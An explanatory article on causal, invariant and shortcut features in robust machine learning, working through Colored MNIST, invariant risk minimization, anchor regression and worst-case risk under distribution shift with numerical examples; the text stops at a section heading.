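# Causal features and shortcut features in robust learning

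## What causal, invariant and shortcut features are

In machine learning, a predictive model is a function that takes an input, such as a patient's records and chest scan, and predicts an outcome, such as whether the patient has pneumonia. The outcome is called the label, and the properties of the input that are relevant to it are called features. Developers fit the model to examples whose labels they already know. The fitted model may rely on features that help cause the outcome or on features that merely occur with it in those examples. Both kinds can predict well on similar data. Robust learning is the study of which features still predict the outcome when the data change, and how to get a model to use them.

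Developers usually train models by empirical risk minimization (ERM), choosing the function with the lowest average error on the training data. This objective does not refer to causes. The justification for ERM assumes that later examples will come from the same distribution (the same underlying mix of cases) as the training data. The usual test relies on the same assumption, because developers test on a random sample of the same data.

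An environment, or domain, is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital or one year. A distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data the model is later used on. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on data from a distribution other than the training one. Researchers can estimate it by holding out a whole environment for testing, if they know which environment each example came from. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) points out that common practice discards this information. For example, the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard image dataset, came from different writers under different conditions, but the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets would have similar mixes of writers.

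### A risk factor, a symptom and a hospital marker

Suppose a model predicts pneumonia from three features: whether the patient smokes, whether the scan shows a cloudy patch in the lung, and where a small metal token sits in the corner of the scan.

Smoking is a causal feature, an input that has a causal influence on the outcome. Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, select features by this criterion for 16 prediction tasks on tabular data. The cloudy patch on a scan is an anti-causal feature because the infection produces it, so the influence runs from the label to the input. The token is a shortcut feature, neither causal nor anti-causal. Radiology technicians place it on the patient before taking the picture. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, recount that Zech and colleagues found in 2018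 that a pneumonia model had learned to detect it. Technicians at different hospitals put the token in slightly different places, so its position reveals the hospital, and some hospitals see far more pneumonia than others. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe how the model made reasonably good predictions despite having learned little about pneumonia, but surprisingly poor ones on scans from new hospitals.

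Whether a feature is causal or anti-causal can depend on where the label comes from. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) treats recognizing handwritten digits as anti-causal, because the writer's intention to write a 7 produces the image of a 7. Arjovsky and colleagues close their paper with a dialogue in which one speaker objects that most image labels are human annotations. An annotator assigns the label after looking at the picture, so the picture is the cause. The other speaker answers with an X-ray whose label comes from a biopsy rather than from the X-ray itself. By the same reasoning, a cloudy patch on an X-ray is anti-causal if the label is a laboratory test for infection and causal if the label is a radiologist's reading of that X-ray.

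### Causal, invariant and robust are different properties

An invariant feature is one whose relation to the label is the same in every environment considered. This is a statistical property, so a feature can have it without causing the label. Bell and Wang give the example of the tides and the brightness of the night. The phase of the moon drives both, so tidal range predicts brightness well and presumably will continue to, but changing the tide would not change the brightness.

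Symptoms are a harder case because their "relation to the label" can mean two things. Suppose that at every hospital, the cloudy patch appears in 80 percent of patients with pneumonia and 10 percent of patients without it. The probability of the symptom given the disease is then stable, but the probability of the disease given the symptom, which is what a doctor wants, still changes with the base rate. If 10 percent of the scanned patients have pneumonia, a patient with a patch has pneumonia with probability 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or 47 percent. If 40 percent have it, the probability is 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.06), or 84 percent. Schölkopf and colleagues therefore advise modeling the input given the label in anti-causal problems, where the label causes the input, and then using Bayes' rule with the new place's base rate to get the probability of the label given the input.

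Sometimes even this correction is unnecessary. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) considers environments that differ only in how common the causes are. The probability of the label given its causes is fixed, and so is the probability of the effects given the label:

P(causes, label, effects | environment) = P(causes | environment) × P(label | causes) × P(effects | label)

Only the first factor on the right depends on the environment, and it drops out once the causes are known. For example, if one hospital has more pneumonia only because more of its patients smoke, a prediction based on both smoking and the patch is correct at both hospitals without adjustment. A predictor can therefore be invariant even if it uses a symptom.

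A small example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows how easily a regression can lose this invariance. A cause X₁ has variance σ². The label Y equals X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and an effect X₂ equals Y plus noise of variance 1. Regressing Y on X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 whatever σ² is. Regressing Y on both gives X₁ the weight 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ the weight σ²/(σ² + 1). These weights are about 0.09 and 0.91 in an environment with σ² = 10, and about 0.05 and 0.95 with σ² = 20. Nearly all the weight falls on the effect because it is the more precise indicator of Y. The weights change between environments because the amount of noise in Y changes, even though the mechanism that produces X₂ from Y stays the same.

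Causes can also fail to be invariant. Suppose smoking doubles the risk of pneumonia in a city with clean air and quadruples it in a city with bad air, and the model has no measure of air quality. Smoking is a cause in both cities, but a rule learned in one is wrong in the other. Schölkopf and colleagues class this as a kind of concept drift, in which the function from cause to effect changes. Arjovsky and colleagues exclude it by definition. Their valid environments are those in which the expected label, given its direct causes, stays the same, while the other variables may change in any way. They state that a predictor is invariant over this set exactly when it uses only the direct causes of the label. "Causal" and "invariant" are therefore equivalent for a particular and very wide set of environments, and the equivalence no longer holds when the set is narrower or when the mechanism behind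 the label can change.

Robustness is a third property, and it describes predictors. A predictor is robust if its worst-case risk is low. Worst-case risk is the largest expected error a predictor has over a stated set of possible shifts. If Rₑ(f) is the expected error of predictor f in environment e, the worst-case risk is the maximum of Rₑ(f) over all e in the set. A predictor that always returns the same number is about as invariant as a predictor can be, but Arjovsky and colleagues note that its predictive power is weak. Conversely, a predictor whose accuracy varies across environments may still be more accurate in its worst environment than a perfectly steady predictor is in any environment.

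### What "shortcut" means

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) note in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* that the literature has no agreed definition of "shortcut". The competing definitions classify different features as shortcuts.

The most influential definition, from Geirhos and colleagues, identifies shortcuts by their failure under distribution shift. They sort decision rules into nested sets. Only some possible rules fit the training data, and only some of those also work on a test set from the same distribution. The rest overfit. Shortcuts are the rules that pass this test but fail on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which differ systematically from the training data. A shortcut feature, likewise, helps on the ordinary test and fails on the OOD test. The rules that pass both tests are the intended solution, though they concede that which solution is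 intended depends on who is judging. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, similarly call features "spurious", the more common word for much the same thing, because their link to the label tends to change under real-world shifts.

Other authors start from causation. Bellamy, Hernán and Beam (2022), in *A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction*, characterize shortcuts by their place in a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In statistics generally, a spurious correlation is simply a non-causal one. Machine learning papers seldom use the word so strictly: of the 287 that Bell and Wang classified, 12 relied on a causal definition, about 4 percent, while 44 percent appealed to generalization and 36 percent to relevance to the task. (A paper could fall into several classes.)

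Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) also use relevance as the criterion in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, and they accept that whether a feature is a shortcut then depends on the task. If the task is to tell water birds from land birds by their bodies, the background of the photograph is a shortcut, but if the task is to sort the birds by habitat, the background is the relevant feature and the body is the spurious one.

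Finally, some definitions include ease of learning. Li and colleagues require a shortcut to be both easy to learn and misleading. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) compare two features and define the shortcut as the one that is easier for the model to extract but predicts the label less reliably.

From here on, a shortcut feature is a non-causal feature that predicts the label in training but may fail under the shifts that matter. *ShortKit-ML*, a framework for detecting shortcuts in medical images, similarly combines lack of causation with instability. Under this definition, if someone plans to use the model outside its training hospitals, the metal token is a shortcut even while the model is used only in those hospitals, where the token works. A symptom is a shortcut only if some shift that matters could break its link to the disease. The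 definition doesn't include ease of learning, because causes can also be easy to learn, and whether models favor easy features is a question for experiments.

### Colored MNIST

The standard synthetic example of a shortcut is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built from the MNIST handwritten digits. The task is to classify each digit as 0–4 or 5–9. They first label each image by its digit, then flip a random 25 percent of these labels to obtain the final labels. They color each image red or green to match its final label, then flip the color with a probability of 20 percent in one training environment, 10 percent in the other, and 90 percent in the test environment.

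In this construction, the digit's shape is a cause of the label, and its color is an effect of the label. Unlike the cloudy patch, the color is produced by a mechanism that changes between environments. The flipping probabilities determine how accurate a rule is if it uses only the shape or only the color.

| Environment | Color flipped | Accuracy of the shape rule | Accuracy of the color rule |
|---|---|---|---|
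| Training 1 | 20% | 75% | 80% |
| Training 2 | 10% | 75% | 90% |
| Test | 90% | 75% | 10% |

*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), which reuses the set-up, puts 30,000 images in each training environment. Because the environments are the same size, the color rule is right on 85 percent of the pooled training data and the shape rule on 75 percent. Combining the rules does not improve accuracy, because when they disagree, color favors its answer by odds of 85 to 15 and shape by only 75 to 25. The most accurate rule on this data therefore always follows color, and ERM is working correctly when it learns that rule.

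The measured results agree. A neural network trained with ERM reached 87.4 percent accuracy in the training environments and 17.1 percent at test. Its training accuracy was slightly above the 85 percent that using color alone would give, probably because the network also memorized some training images. Its test accuracy was slightly above 10 percent, so it did not rely on color alone. A network given only gray images scored 73.5 percent in training and 73.0 percent at test. The paper's own method, which adds a penalty when the best final classifier differs between environments, scored 70.8 and 66.9 percent.

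One rule can be more robust than another without being invariant. Over the two training environments, the color rule has a worst-case accuracy of 80 percent and the shape rule 75 percent, so the color rule is more robust there, although it is neither causal nor invariant. It stays more robust as long as the color flips less than 25 percent of the time in every environment considered. If the set of shifts includes an environment where the color flips more often than that, the shape rule is safer. In the test environment, the color flips 90 percent of the time. The invariant feature need not be shape, however. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) includes versions of the experiment in which the color is invariant and the digit is not.

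### Three ways a model comes to rely on a shortcut

Colored MNIST illustrates only one way a shortcut can arise. Hermann and colleagues define two properties that help distinguish the different ways. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label in the training data. Availability is how easily a given model can extract and use the feature, regardless of its predictivity.

In Colored MNIST, the shortcut (color) predicts the label better than the causal feature (shape) because its link to the label is less noisy. Such cases are fairly common in medicine, where a causal risk factor may shift the odds only slightly. More data of the same kind will not help, since even a perfect learner with unlimited examples would rely on color. Preferring shape requires information from outside the pooled data, such as a comparison of environments or knowledge of how the digits came to be colored.

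A shortcut can also be exactly as predictive as the intended feature, and more available. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. Because shape and location agreed on every image (complete correlation), several different rules fit the training data equally well. This is underspecification, and training error could not be used to choose between the rules. The network used location, and it fell to random guessing once location no longer matched shape. Geirhos and colleagues add that a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because its design makes it largely indifferent to where an object appears. Availability therefore depends on the model. Even a few images in which shape and location disagree would help distinguish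 the rules, which thousands more of the original kind could not do.

A model can also rely on a shortcut that is less predictive than the intended feature because the shortcut is so available. In synthetic data, Hermann and colleagues found networks that relied too heavily on a feature of predictivity 0.85 at the expense of one of predictivity 0.9, after they had made the less predictive feature's signal 64 times as large. An optimal classifier can also use the less predictive feature when the two are correlated, so they measured how much more the networks relied on it than an optimal classifier would. The problem in this case is the training procedure or the architecture, since a model that shifted its weight to the more predictive feature would gain accuracy even on data from the training distribution. In Colored MNIST, by contrast, shifting to the intended feature lowers training accuracy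 by ten points and improves accuracy only where the color flips more than 25 percent of the time.

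## What theory promises for causal predictors, and how large a shift it takes

The main theoretical case for causal features is a guarantee about worst-case risk. Suppose the outcome Y equals some function of its direct causes plus noise. (A direct cause influences Y without going through another variable in the model.) Suppose also that shifts can set every variable except Y to any value, but leave that function and the noise alone. Then the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk applies the same function to the direct causes and ignores every other feature. In symbols, where F is the set of environments that such shifts can produce:

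f_causal = the f that minimizes max over e in F of Eₑ[(Y − f(X))²]

### Where the guarantee comes from and why it holds

Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, traces the idea to the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who realized in 1943 that the relation between an outcome and its direct causes stays the same when something disturbs the other variables. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, used this invariance to look for causes. Their method, invariant causal prediction, tests for each subset of the features whether the distribution of the outcome Y given that subset is the same across several environments. It keeps only the features that belong to every subset that passes. If the tests have a 5 percent error rate, there is at least a 95 percent probability that every feature the method keeps is a direct cause.

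Invariant causal prediction is a method for finding causes, which is a separate problem from predicting well. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, used the same idea to derive a result about prediction. They assume that some subset of the features has the same relation to Y in the training and test environments, while everything else may change arbitrarily. The best predictor from that subset then has the lowest worst-case risk, because in one possible test environment the remaining features are pure noise, and no predictor can do better there than one that ignores them. The subset can include features that are not causes, but the direct causes always qualify if no shift acts on Y itself. The two methods can therefore choose very different features. When all the training environments are identical, invariant causal prediction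 returns no features, whereas the method of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues uses every feature.

Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning*, give a short proof that also covers nonlinear functions. Imagine an intervention that forces all the inputs to fixed values a. The noise in Y is then independent of the inputs, so the expected squared error of a predictor f is

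(f_causal(a) − f(a))² + variance of the noise

For the causal predictor, the first term is zero for every a. Any other predictor differs from it at some a, and has a larger error than the causal predictor under an intervention that sets the inputs to that a. Therefore, only the causal predictor has the lowest worst-case risk.

The interventions in this proof are drastic because they cut every effect of Y off from Y, just as a fever stops being a sign of infection if a drug caused it. The guarantee also bounds only the worst-case error. As Nastl and Hardt write it, the causal predictor's error in any environment covered by the assumptions is at most the minimax value, the lowest worst-case risk any predictor can achieve. Another predictor may still have a much lower error in the environment where the model is deployed.

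### A worked example

How much lower depends on the size of the shift. A three-variable example from Arjovsky and colleagues can illustrate this. Here, the cause X₁ and the independent noise terms N and M each have mean 0 and variance 1. The outcome is Y = X₁ + N, and its effect is X₂ = Y + M. X₁ might be exposure to smoke, Y the severity of a lung disease, and X₂ a reading from a scan.

With the cause alone, the best prediction of Y is X₁ itself. The error is N, so the mean squared error is 1.

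When the effect X₂ is the only predictor, the best coefficient is its covariance with Y divided by its variance. Y has variance 2, X₂ has variance 3, and their covariance is 2, so the coefficient is 2/3. The mean squared error is 2 − 2²/3 = 2/3, which is lower than the error from using the cause alone.

The best predictor that uses both features is their average, (X₁ + X₂)/2, because Y is X₁ plus noise of variance 1 and X₂ is Y plus noise of the same variance. Its error is (N − M)/2, which has variance (1 + 1)/4 = 1/2. ERM learns this predictor if it has enough data.

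Now suppose that the scanner gets worse and the variance of M becomes v. The predictor trained on both features still weights them equally, so its error is (1 + v)/4. The error of the cause alone stays at 1, so the cause alone has the lower error only when v exceeds 3, that is, when the variance of the noise in the effect has more than tripled. The predictor trained on the effect alone is more fragile, since its error is (2 + 4v)/9, which exceeds 1 once v is above 1.75.

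The threshold depends on how precise the effect was in training. If M had variance s in training, the same calculation shows that the cause alone predicts better when v exceeds 1 + 2s, so in this model the noise variance always has to more than double. It has to rise twelvefold, to 1.2, for a very precise effect with s = 0.1, but only 2.25-fold, to 9, for an imprecise one with s = 4.

A reversed sign does much more damage. Suppose the later environment has X₂ = −Y + M, with the variance of M still 1. The trained predictor now returns (X₁ − Y + M)/2 = (M − N)/2, so the useful information from X₁ cancels out. Its error is X₁ + 3N/2 − M/2, with variance 1 + 9/4 + 1/4 = 3.5. Always predicting 0 would give an error of only 2. The predictor trained on the effect alone has an error of 6. The test environment of Colored MNIST has this kind of reversal, since the color there usually points to the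 wrong label.

The link doesn't have to reverse completely for the cause to win. If X₂ = cY + M, the trained predictor's error is

[(1 − c)² + (2 − c)² + 1] / 4

The error exceeds 1 when c falls below about 0.38, a loss of roughly three-fifths of the link's strength, or rises above 2.62. A moderately stronger link reduces the error, to 0.375 at c = 1.5.

These figures compare the predictors in one later environment at a time. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also compare averages, in a model where the strength of the link between Y and its effect varies randomly across environments. If the mean strength is zero, they prove that a least squares predictor trained on all the features does no better on average than one that uses only the causes. If the mean is not zero, the causes win on average once the link varies enough. In the example here, if c has mean 1 and variance u in later environments,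 the predictor trained at c = 1 has an average error of (1 + u)/2, so the cause alone is better on average only when u exceeds 1. If c is normally distributed, this happens only when the link's sign is reversed in more than about 16 percent of environments.

### What happens when an assumption fails

The guarantee assumes that the data include all the direct causes of Y, that the mechanism behind Y stays the same, and that the shifts can be arbitrarily large.

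Causes are often missing from the data. Peters and colleagues note that a prediction may not be invariant if it uses only some of the direct causes, or replaces them with indirect ones. In the example, suppose nobody recorded X₁ and its variance changes from 1 to k. The data then contain no causes of Y, so a causal predictor can only return the mean of Y, and its error is k + 1. The predictor trained on the effect has an error of (k + 5)/9. At k = 10, the errors are 11 and 1.67. The effect is the more robust feature here because it still reflects changes in the unrecorded cause.

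A hidden confounder, an unrecorded variable that influences both a feature and the outcome, causes a related problem. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, use a model in which

X = A + H + noise
Y = X + 2H + noise

Here H is the hidden confounder, A is +1 or −1 depending on the environment, and H and both noise terms have variance 1. The causal coefficient of X is 1. Least squares gives 1.67, because a high X suggests a high H. If the mean of H shifts by t, the causal coefficient has an error of 5 + 4t² and least squares has an error of about 3.67 + 1.78t², so least squares is better for every t. The paper reports the same ranking when a hidden confounder shifts, and concludes that using direct causal effects doesn't protect against arbitrary shifts.

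The mechanism can also change. Suppose a new virus raises the severity of disease by t at every level of smoke exposure, so that Y = X₁ + t + N. A predictor that uses only the cause has an error of 1 + t², because smoke exposure contains no information about the virus. The scan does contain some, and the predictor trained on both features has an error of (2 + t²)/4, which is lower for every t.

Developers can't rule out these failures by testing on their training data. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues note that developers can test whether a relation is the same across the training environments, but whether it will hold in a new one has to be assumed. They believe that any nontrivial claim about an unseen environment requires some assumption of this kind.

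The causal predictor is so conservative because of the third assumption, unbounded shifts. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020) note in *A causal framework for distribution generalization* that in linear models with bounded interventions, other predictors can have a lower worst-case risk than the causal one. In the example, suppose the variance of M can rise to V but no further. A predictor that gives weight w to X₂ and 1 − w to X₁ has a worst-case risk of (1 − w)² + w²V. The best weight is w = 1/(1 + V), which is positive however large V is, and it gives a worst-case risk of V/(1 + V). For V = 3, the weight on the effect is 1/4 and the worst-case risk is 0.75, compared with 1 for both the cause alone and the ERM predictor over the same set of shifts.

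Bounding the shift doesn't always make the effect worth using, however. Even a small set of environments can justify the causal predictor if the effect's relationship with Y reverses between them. Suppose there are only two environments, one with X₂ = Y + M and one with X₂ = −Y + M. For a predictor aX₁ + bX₂, the average error across the two is (1 − a)² + 1 + 3b². This is at least 1, and it equals 1 only when a = 1 and b = 0. The larger of the two errors can't be less than their average, so the cause alone has the lowest worst-case risk.

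### Anchor regression as the middle case

Anchor regression, the method Rothenhäusler and colleagues propose, lets the developer choose a point between ERM and the causal predictor. It requires an anchor A, a variable that records a source of differences in the training data and that nothing else in the model influences. The anchor might be the hospital or the year. Let R = Y − Xb be the prediction error for coefficients b. The method splits R into the part that A can predict, written P(R), and the rest. If the anchor is the hospital, P(R) is the average error at each hospital. The method then chooses b to minimize

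E[(R − P(R))²] + γ E[P(R)²]

When γ = 1, the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the result is least squares. A larger γ more heavily penalizes errors that differ systematically between hospitals. As γ grows without limit, the result approaches two-stage least squares, a standard method for estimating causal effects. This method gives the causal coefficients if the anchor varies the features enough and influences Y only through them.

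The main theorem is that, for linear models, the quantity above equals the worst-case squared error over a set of shifts. These are shifts in the directions the anchor moved the variables during training, with a squared size of up to γ times what the anchor produced there. Choosing γ therefore means choosing a bound on the shift.

The model with the hidden confounder shows the trade-off. The anchor moves X by 1 in either direction, so γ = 5 protects against shifts in X of up to √5, or about 2.24. The anchor coefficient is (4 + γ)/(2 + γ), which is 1.29 at γ = 5. The equations give these mean squared errors:

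| Shift in X | Least squares (1.67) | Anchor regression, γ = 5 (1.29) | Causal coefficient (1.00) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.22 | 4.02 | 5.00 |
| 1.8 | 4.66 | 4.28 | 5.00 |
| 2.24 | 5.44 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| 4 | 10.33 | 5.33 | 5.00 |

The causal coefficient beats least squares only when the shift exceeds 2, twice its size in training, and it beats this version of anchor regression only when the shift exceeds about 3.46. In similar synthetic experiments, Nastl and Hardt also found that causal features gave the best accuracy in the new domain only when the shift was strong. They went on to test causal features on real tabular data because they doubt that the theorem's assumptions are realistic, though they don't dispute the theorem itself.

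Anchor regression works the same way in the example with X₁ and X₂. Bühlmann states the theorem for random shifts as well as fixed ones, so extra noise in X₂ counts as a shift. Suppose half the variance of M comes from differences between hospitals, because some scanners read high and others low. Then γ = 5 covers a noise variance of up to 0.5 + 5 × 0.5 = 3, and anchor regression gives X₂ a weight of 1/4. This is the predictor that had the lowest worst-case risk for V = 3.

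Bühlmann suggests several ways to choose γ. Developers can decide in advance how much protection they want, or leave out whole environments and see which γ gives the lowest worst-case error on them. If all variables are normally distributed, γ also corresponds to a quantile of the error across values of the anchor, and is about 3.84 for the 95th percentile. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) adds a nonlinear version of anchor regression and applies it to nine intensive-care databases, and *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (2026) proposes a variant for rare shifts.

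Unlike the causal predictor, anchor regression can protect against shifts in Y or in a hidden confounder if the anchor moved those variables in training. But it can't protect against shifts in directions absent from the training data. If all the hospitals had used identical scanners, no value of γ would have reduced the weight on X₂. The theorem also keeps the model's coefficients fixed, so it doesn't cover a shift that reverses a coefficient's sign. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) studies cases in which the training data are compatible with several models that imply different risks under the shift. It takes the worst case over those models as well as over the shifts, and finds that the ranking of robustness methods differs drastically from the ranking when the data determine the risk.

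### Robust to which shifts?

The table below gives the mean squared errors of four predictors from the example, with the lowest in each row in bold. Each predictor keeps the weights it learned or was given before the shift.

| Later environment | Cause only | Effect only | Both (ERM) | Both, weight 1/4 on the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 1.00 | 0.67 | **0.50** | 0.63 |
| Variance of X₁ rises to 10 | 1.00 | 1.67 | **0.50** | 0.63 |
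| Noise variance in X₂ rises to 3 | 1.00 | 1.56 | 1.00 | **0.75** |
| Noise variance in X₂ rises to 10 | **1.00** | 4.67 | 2.75 | 1.19 |
| Link between Y and X₂ reverses | **1.00** | 6.00 | 3.50 | 1.88 |
| Y rises by 2 for an unrecorded reason | 5.00 | **1.11** | 1.50 | 2.88 |

Every column is the best choice in at least one row. Even the effect alone, the worst choice under most of these shifts, is the best when the outcome changes for a reason that the cause doesn't capture. So the phrase "the most robust features" is meaningful only for a specified set of shifts. Anyone who recommends causal features for robustness is assuming that the important shifts will severely disturb the effects and shortcuts but leave the mechanism behind the outcome alone. That is plausible for the metal token on a chest scan, which a new hospital can place anywhere, but much less so for a symptom that follows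 from the biology of the disease.

### The converse: robust agents must know the causal structure

Theory guarantees that a causal predictor is robust over certain shifts. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a result in the other direction, that an agent that adapts well to a large enough set of shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment. This does not prove that robust predictors must rely on causal features.

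The theorem concerns an agent that observes some variables and makes one decision. Its utility depends on the decision and the state of the environment, as in classification, where the decision is a predicted label. The agent knows which shift has occurred but can't retrain. Its regret is the expected utility of the best policy for the shifted environment minus that of its own policy. The shifts are local interventions, which change a variable's value without reference to the other variables, and random mixtures of these interventions. The theorem requires the agent to handle such shifts in every variable of the environment, including those it can't observe.

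If the agent's policy is optimal under all these shifts, then for almost all such tasks its decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that influences the utility. If the agent instead has small regret, the reconstruction is approximate. Its error grows in proportion to the regret, and it may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove that an approximate causal model is sufficient for low regret.

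The proof finds the mixtures of interventions at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient without seeing any symptoms. Treatment is worth +1 if the patient has the disease and −1 if not, and doing nothing is worth 0, so the doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds one half. Suppose the doctor also knows that an intervention gives the patient the disease with probability p and otherwise changes nothing. If the doctor starts treating when p passes 0.375, the original probability q satisfies 0.375 + 0.625q = 0.5, so q is 0.2. If another intervention first makes everyone smoke and the switch then comes at p = 0.167, the doctor must believe that smoking raises the probability to 0.4. If an intervention on coughing leaves the switching point unchanged, the doctor doesn't regard coughing as a cause of the disease. For intuition,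 *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* explains that an agent can control its utility under all these disturbances only if it knows how the variables just before the utility affect it, then how earlier variables affect those, and so on.

An agent with this knowledge doesn't have to predict only from causes. In Richens and Everitt's main classification example, the label causes the features, so all the agent's inputs are effects, and a predictor restricted to causes would have no inputs. The agent needs to know the causal direction because how it should use an effect depends on what has shifted. For instance, a change in how common the disease is and a change in the scanner both alter the distribution of scans, but they require different corrections.

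The example with X₁ and X₂ shows the same difference, although the theorems are about variables with finitely many values. If the agent knows that the noise variance in X₂ is now v, it gives X₂ a weight of 1/(1 + v) and has an error of v/(1 + v), which is always below 1. If it knows that the link has reversed, it predicts (X₁ − X₂)/2 and has an error of 1/2, the same as in training. A predictor that uses only the cause has an error of 1 in all these environments. It has the lowest worst-case risk when v can be arbitrarily large, but its regret is 1/(1 + v), which is large when v is small, so it would not count as a robust agent in the theorem's sense. Causal knowledge lets an agent keep using effects and even shortcuts if it can tell what has changed, and dropping them is a precaution for when it can't.

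Richens and Everitt acknowledge other limits to the theorem. An agent robust to fewer shifts may have learned only part of the causal model. *General agents contain world models* (2025) suggests that adapting to new tasks in the same environment requires less causal knowledge than adapting to changes in the environment. The proof also excludes tasks in which the decision affects the utility by changing the environment, as a robot's actions do. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to these tasks, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that appears from its title to extend it, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*.

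The theorem also doesn't imply that training will produce such an agent. If the training data don't determine the causal model, no agent can learn it from them, so no agent can be robust in this sense. Richens and Everitt illustrate this with a single feature and a label. With unlimited data from one environment, a learner can learn exactly how often each value of the feature occurs with each label. Without further assumptions, those frequencies are equally compatible with the feature causing the label and with the label causing the feature.

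## Why the causal features may be impossible to find

Developers who expect large shifts may want a model to use only the causal features, but they first have to find out from data which features are causal. Even unlimited data from a single environment may not be enough to identify them, so developers need more information, such as data from several environments or labels that mark the shortcuts. This information helps only under certain conditions, and even when it is sufficient in principle, finding the causal features may take too long.

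### When the shortcut always agrees with the intended feature

Under complete correlation, the training data contain no information about which feature is intended. Suppose the intended feature c(x) equals the shortcut s(x) on every training example. Then, for any function g, the predictors g(c(x)) and g(s(x)) give the same outputs on the training data. They therefore have the same training error and the same value of any penalty that depends only on outputs, labels and environments, so comparing training environments doesn't distinguish them either.

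A training objective can still favor one twin, for example by penalizing large weights. But which twin has smaller weights depends on how available each feature is to the model, as with the stars and moons.

In *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022) make the same point about underspecification, a term they take from D'Amour and colleagues for cases where many distinct predictors do well on held-out data. They argue that in these cases it is difficult to separate the influence of correlated factors without additional supervision.

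A few counterexamples that distinguish the two features may have little effect on which one the model learns. If the intended feature is always correct and the shortcut disagrees with it on 10 of 10,000 training examples, a model that follows the shortcut loses only 0.1 percentage points of training accuracy.

### The Invariant Risk Minimization objective

If a shortcut's link to the label varies between environments, the variation can expose it. Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM), the method Arjovsky and colleagues introduced, turns this idea into a training objective. It splits the model into a representation Φ, which computes features from the input, and a classifier w, which predicts the label from those features. It looks for a representation on which a single classifier is optimal in every environment:

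minimize over Φ and w: the sum over e of Rₑ(w∘Φ)
subject to: in each training environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower error than w

With squared error, the constraint means that the average label for a given value of Φ(x) is the same in every environment. In Colored MNIST, a representation that includes color violates it, because color predicts the label better when it flips 10 percent of the time than when it flips 20 percent. A representation that discards the whole input satisfies the constraint, so the objective also has to minimize the error.

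Checking the constraint means solving another training problem in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore propose a practical version, IRMv1, which absorbs the classifier into Φ and replaces the constraint with a penalty:

minimize over Φ: the sum over e of Rₑ(Φ) + λ × [slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) in w, at w = 1]²

The slope is zero if scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would not reduce the error in that environment. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and λ = 0 gives ERM.

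### Two environments can hide a shortcut

The full objective can fail, as in this small example. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The intended feature C has mean y and variance 1 in every environment. Two shortcuts, Z₁ and Z₂, also have variance 1, and the three features are independent given the label. The shortcuts have means (2y, y) in one training environment and (y, 2y) in the other.

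Each shortcut alone fails the test of invariance. For example, given Z₁, the log-odds of the label (the logarithm of the odds that y = +1) are 4Z₁ in the first environment and 2Z₁ in the second. But the sum Z₁ + Z₂ has mean 3y and variance 2 in both environments, so its log-odds are 3(Z₁ + Z₂) in both. The joint distribution of the sum and the label is also identical in both, so no penalty on differences between environments can rule out the sum.

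The most accurate linear rule that satisfies the IRM constraint therefore uses the shortcuts, with log-odds of 2C + 3(Z₁ + Z₂). A linear classifier trained by ERM on the pooled data would learn the same rule, because the symmetry between the environments gives the shortcuts equal weight. The table gives the accuracy of three rules.

| Environment | Means of Z₁ and Z₂ when y = +1 | Correct log-odds from the sum | C alone | Sum alone | IRM rule from the first two environments |
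|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | (2, 1) | 3 × sum | 84.1% | 98.3% | 99.0% |
| Training 2 | (1, 2) | 3 × sum | 84.1% | 98.3% | 99.0% |
| Possible third | (1, 1) | 2 × sum | 84.1% | 92.1% | 95.6% |
| Reversed | (−2, −1) | −3 × sum | 84.1% | 1.7% | 6.8% |

A third training environment with means (1, 1) would rule out the sum, because the correct multiplier for the sum there is 2 instead of 3. The rule's accuracy would not look alarming, since it is still 95.6 percent in that environment. No other combination aZ₁ + bZ₂ passes in all three environments. The first two require a = b, and the third then requires both to be zero, which leaves only C.

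However, the third environment helps only if its two means don't add up to 3. With means of (3, 0), the sum would still have mean 3y, and adding any number of environments whose means add up to 3 wouldn't change that.

### How many environments are enough

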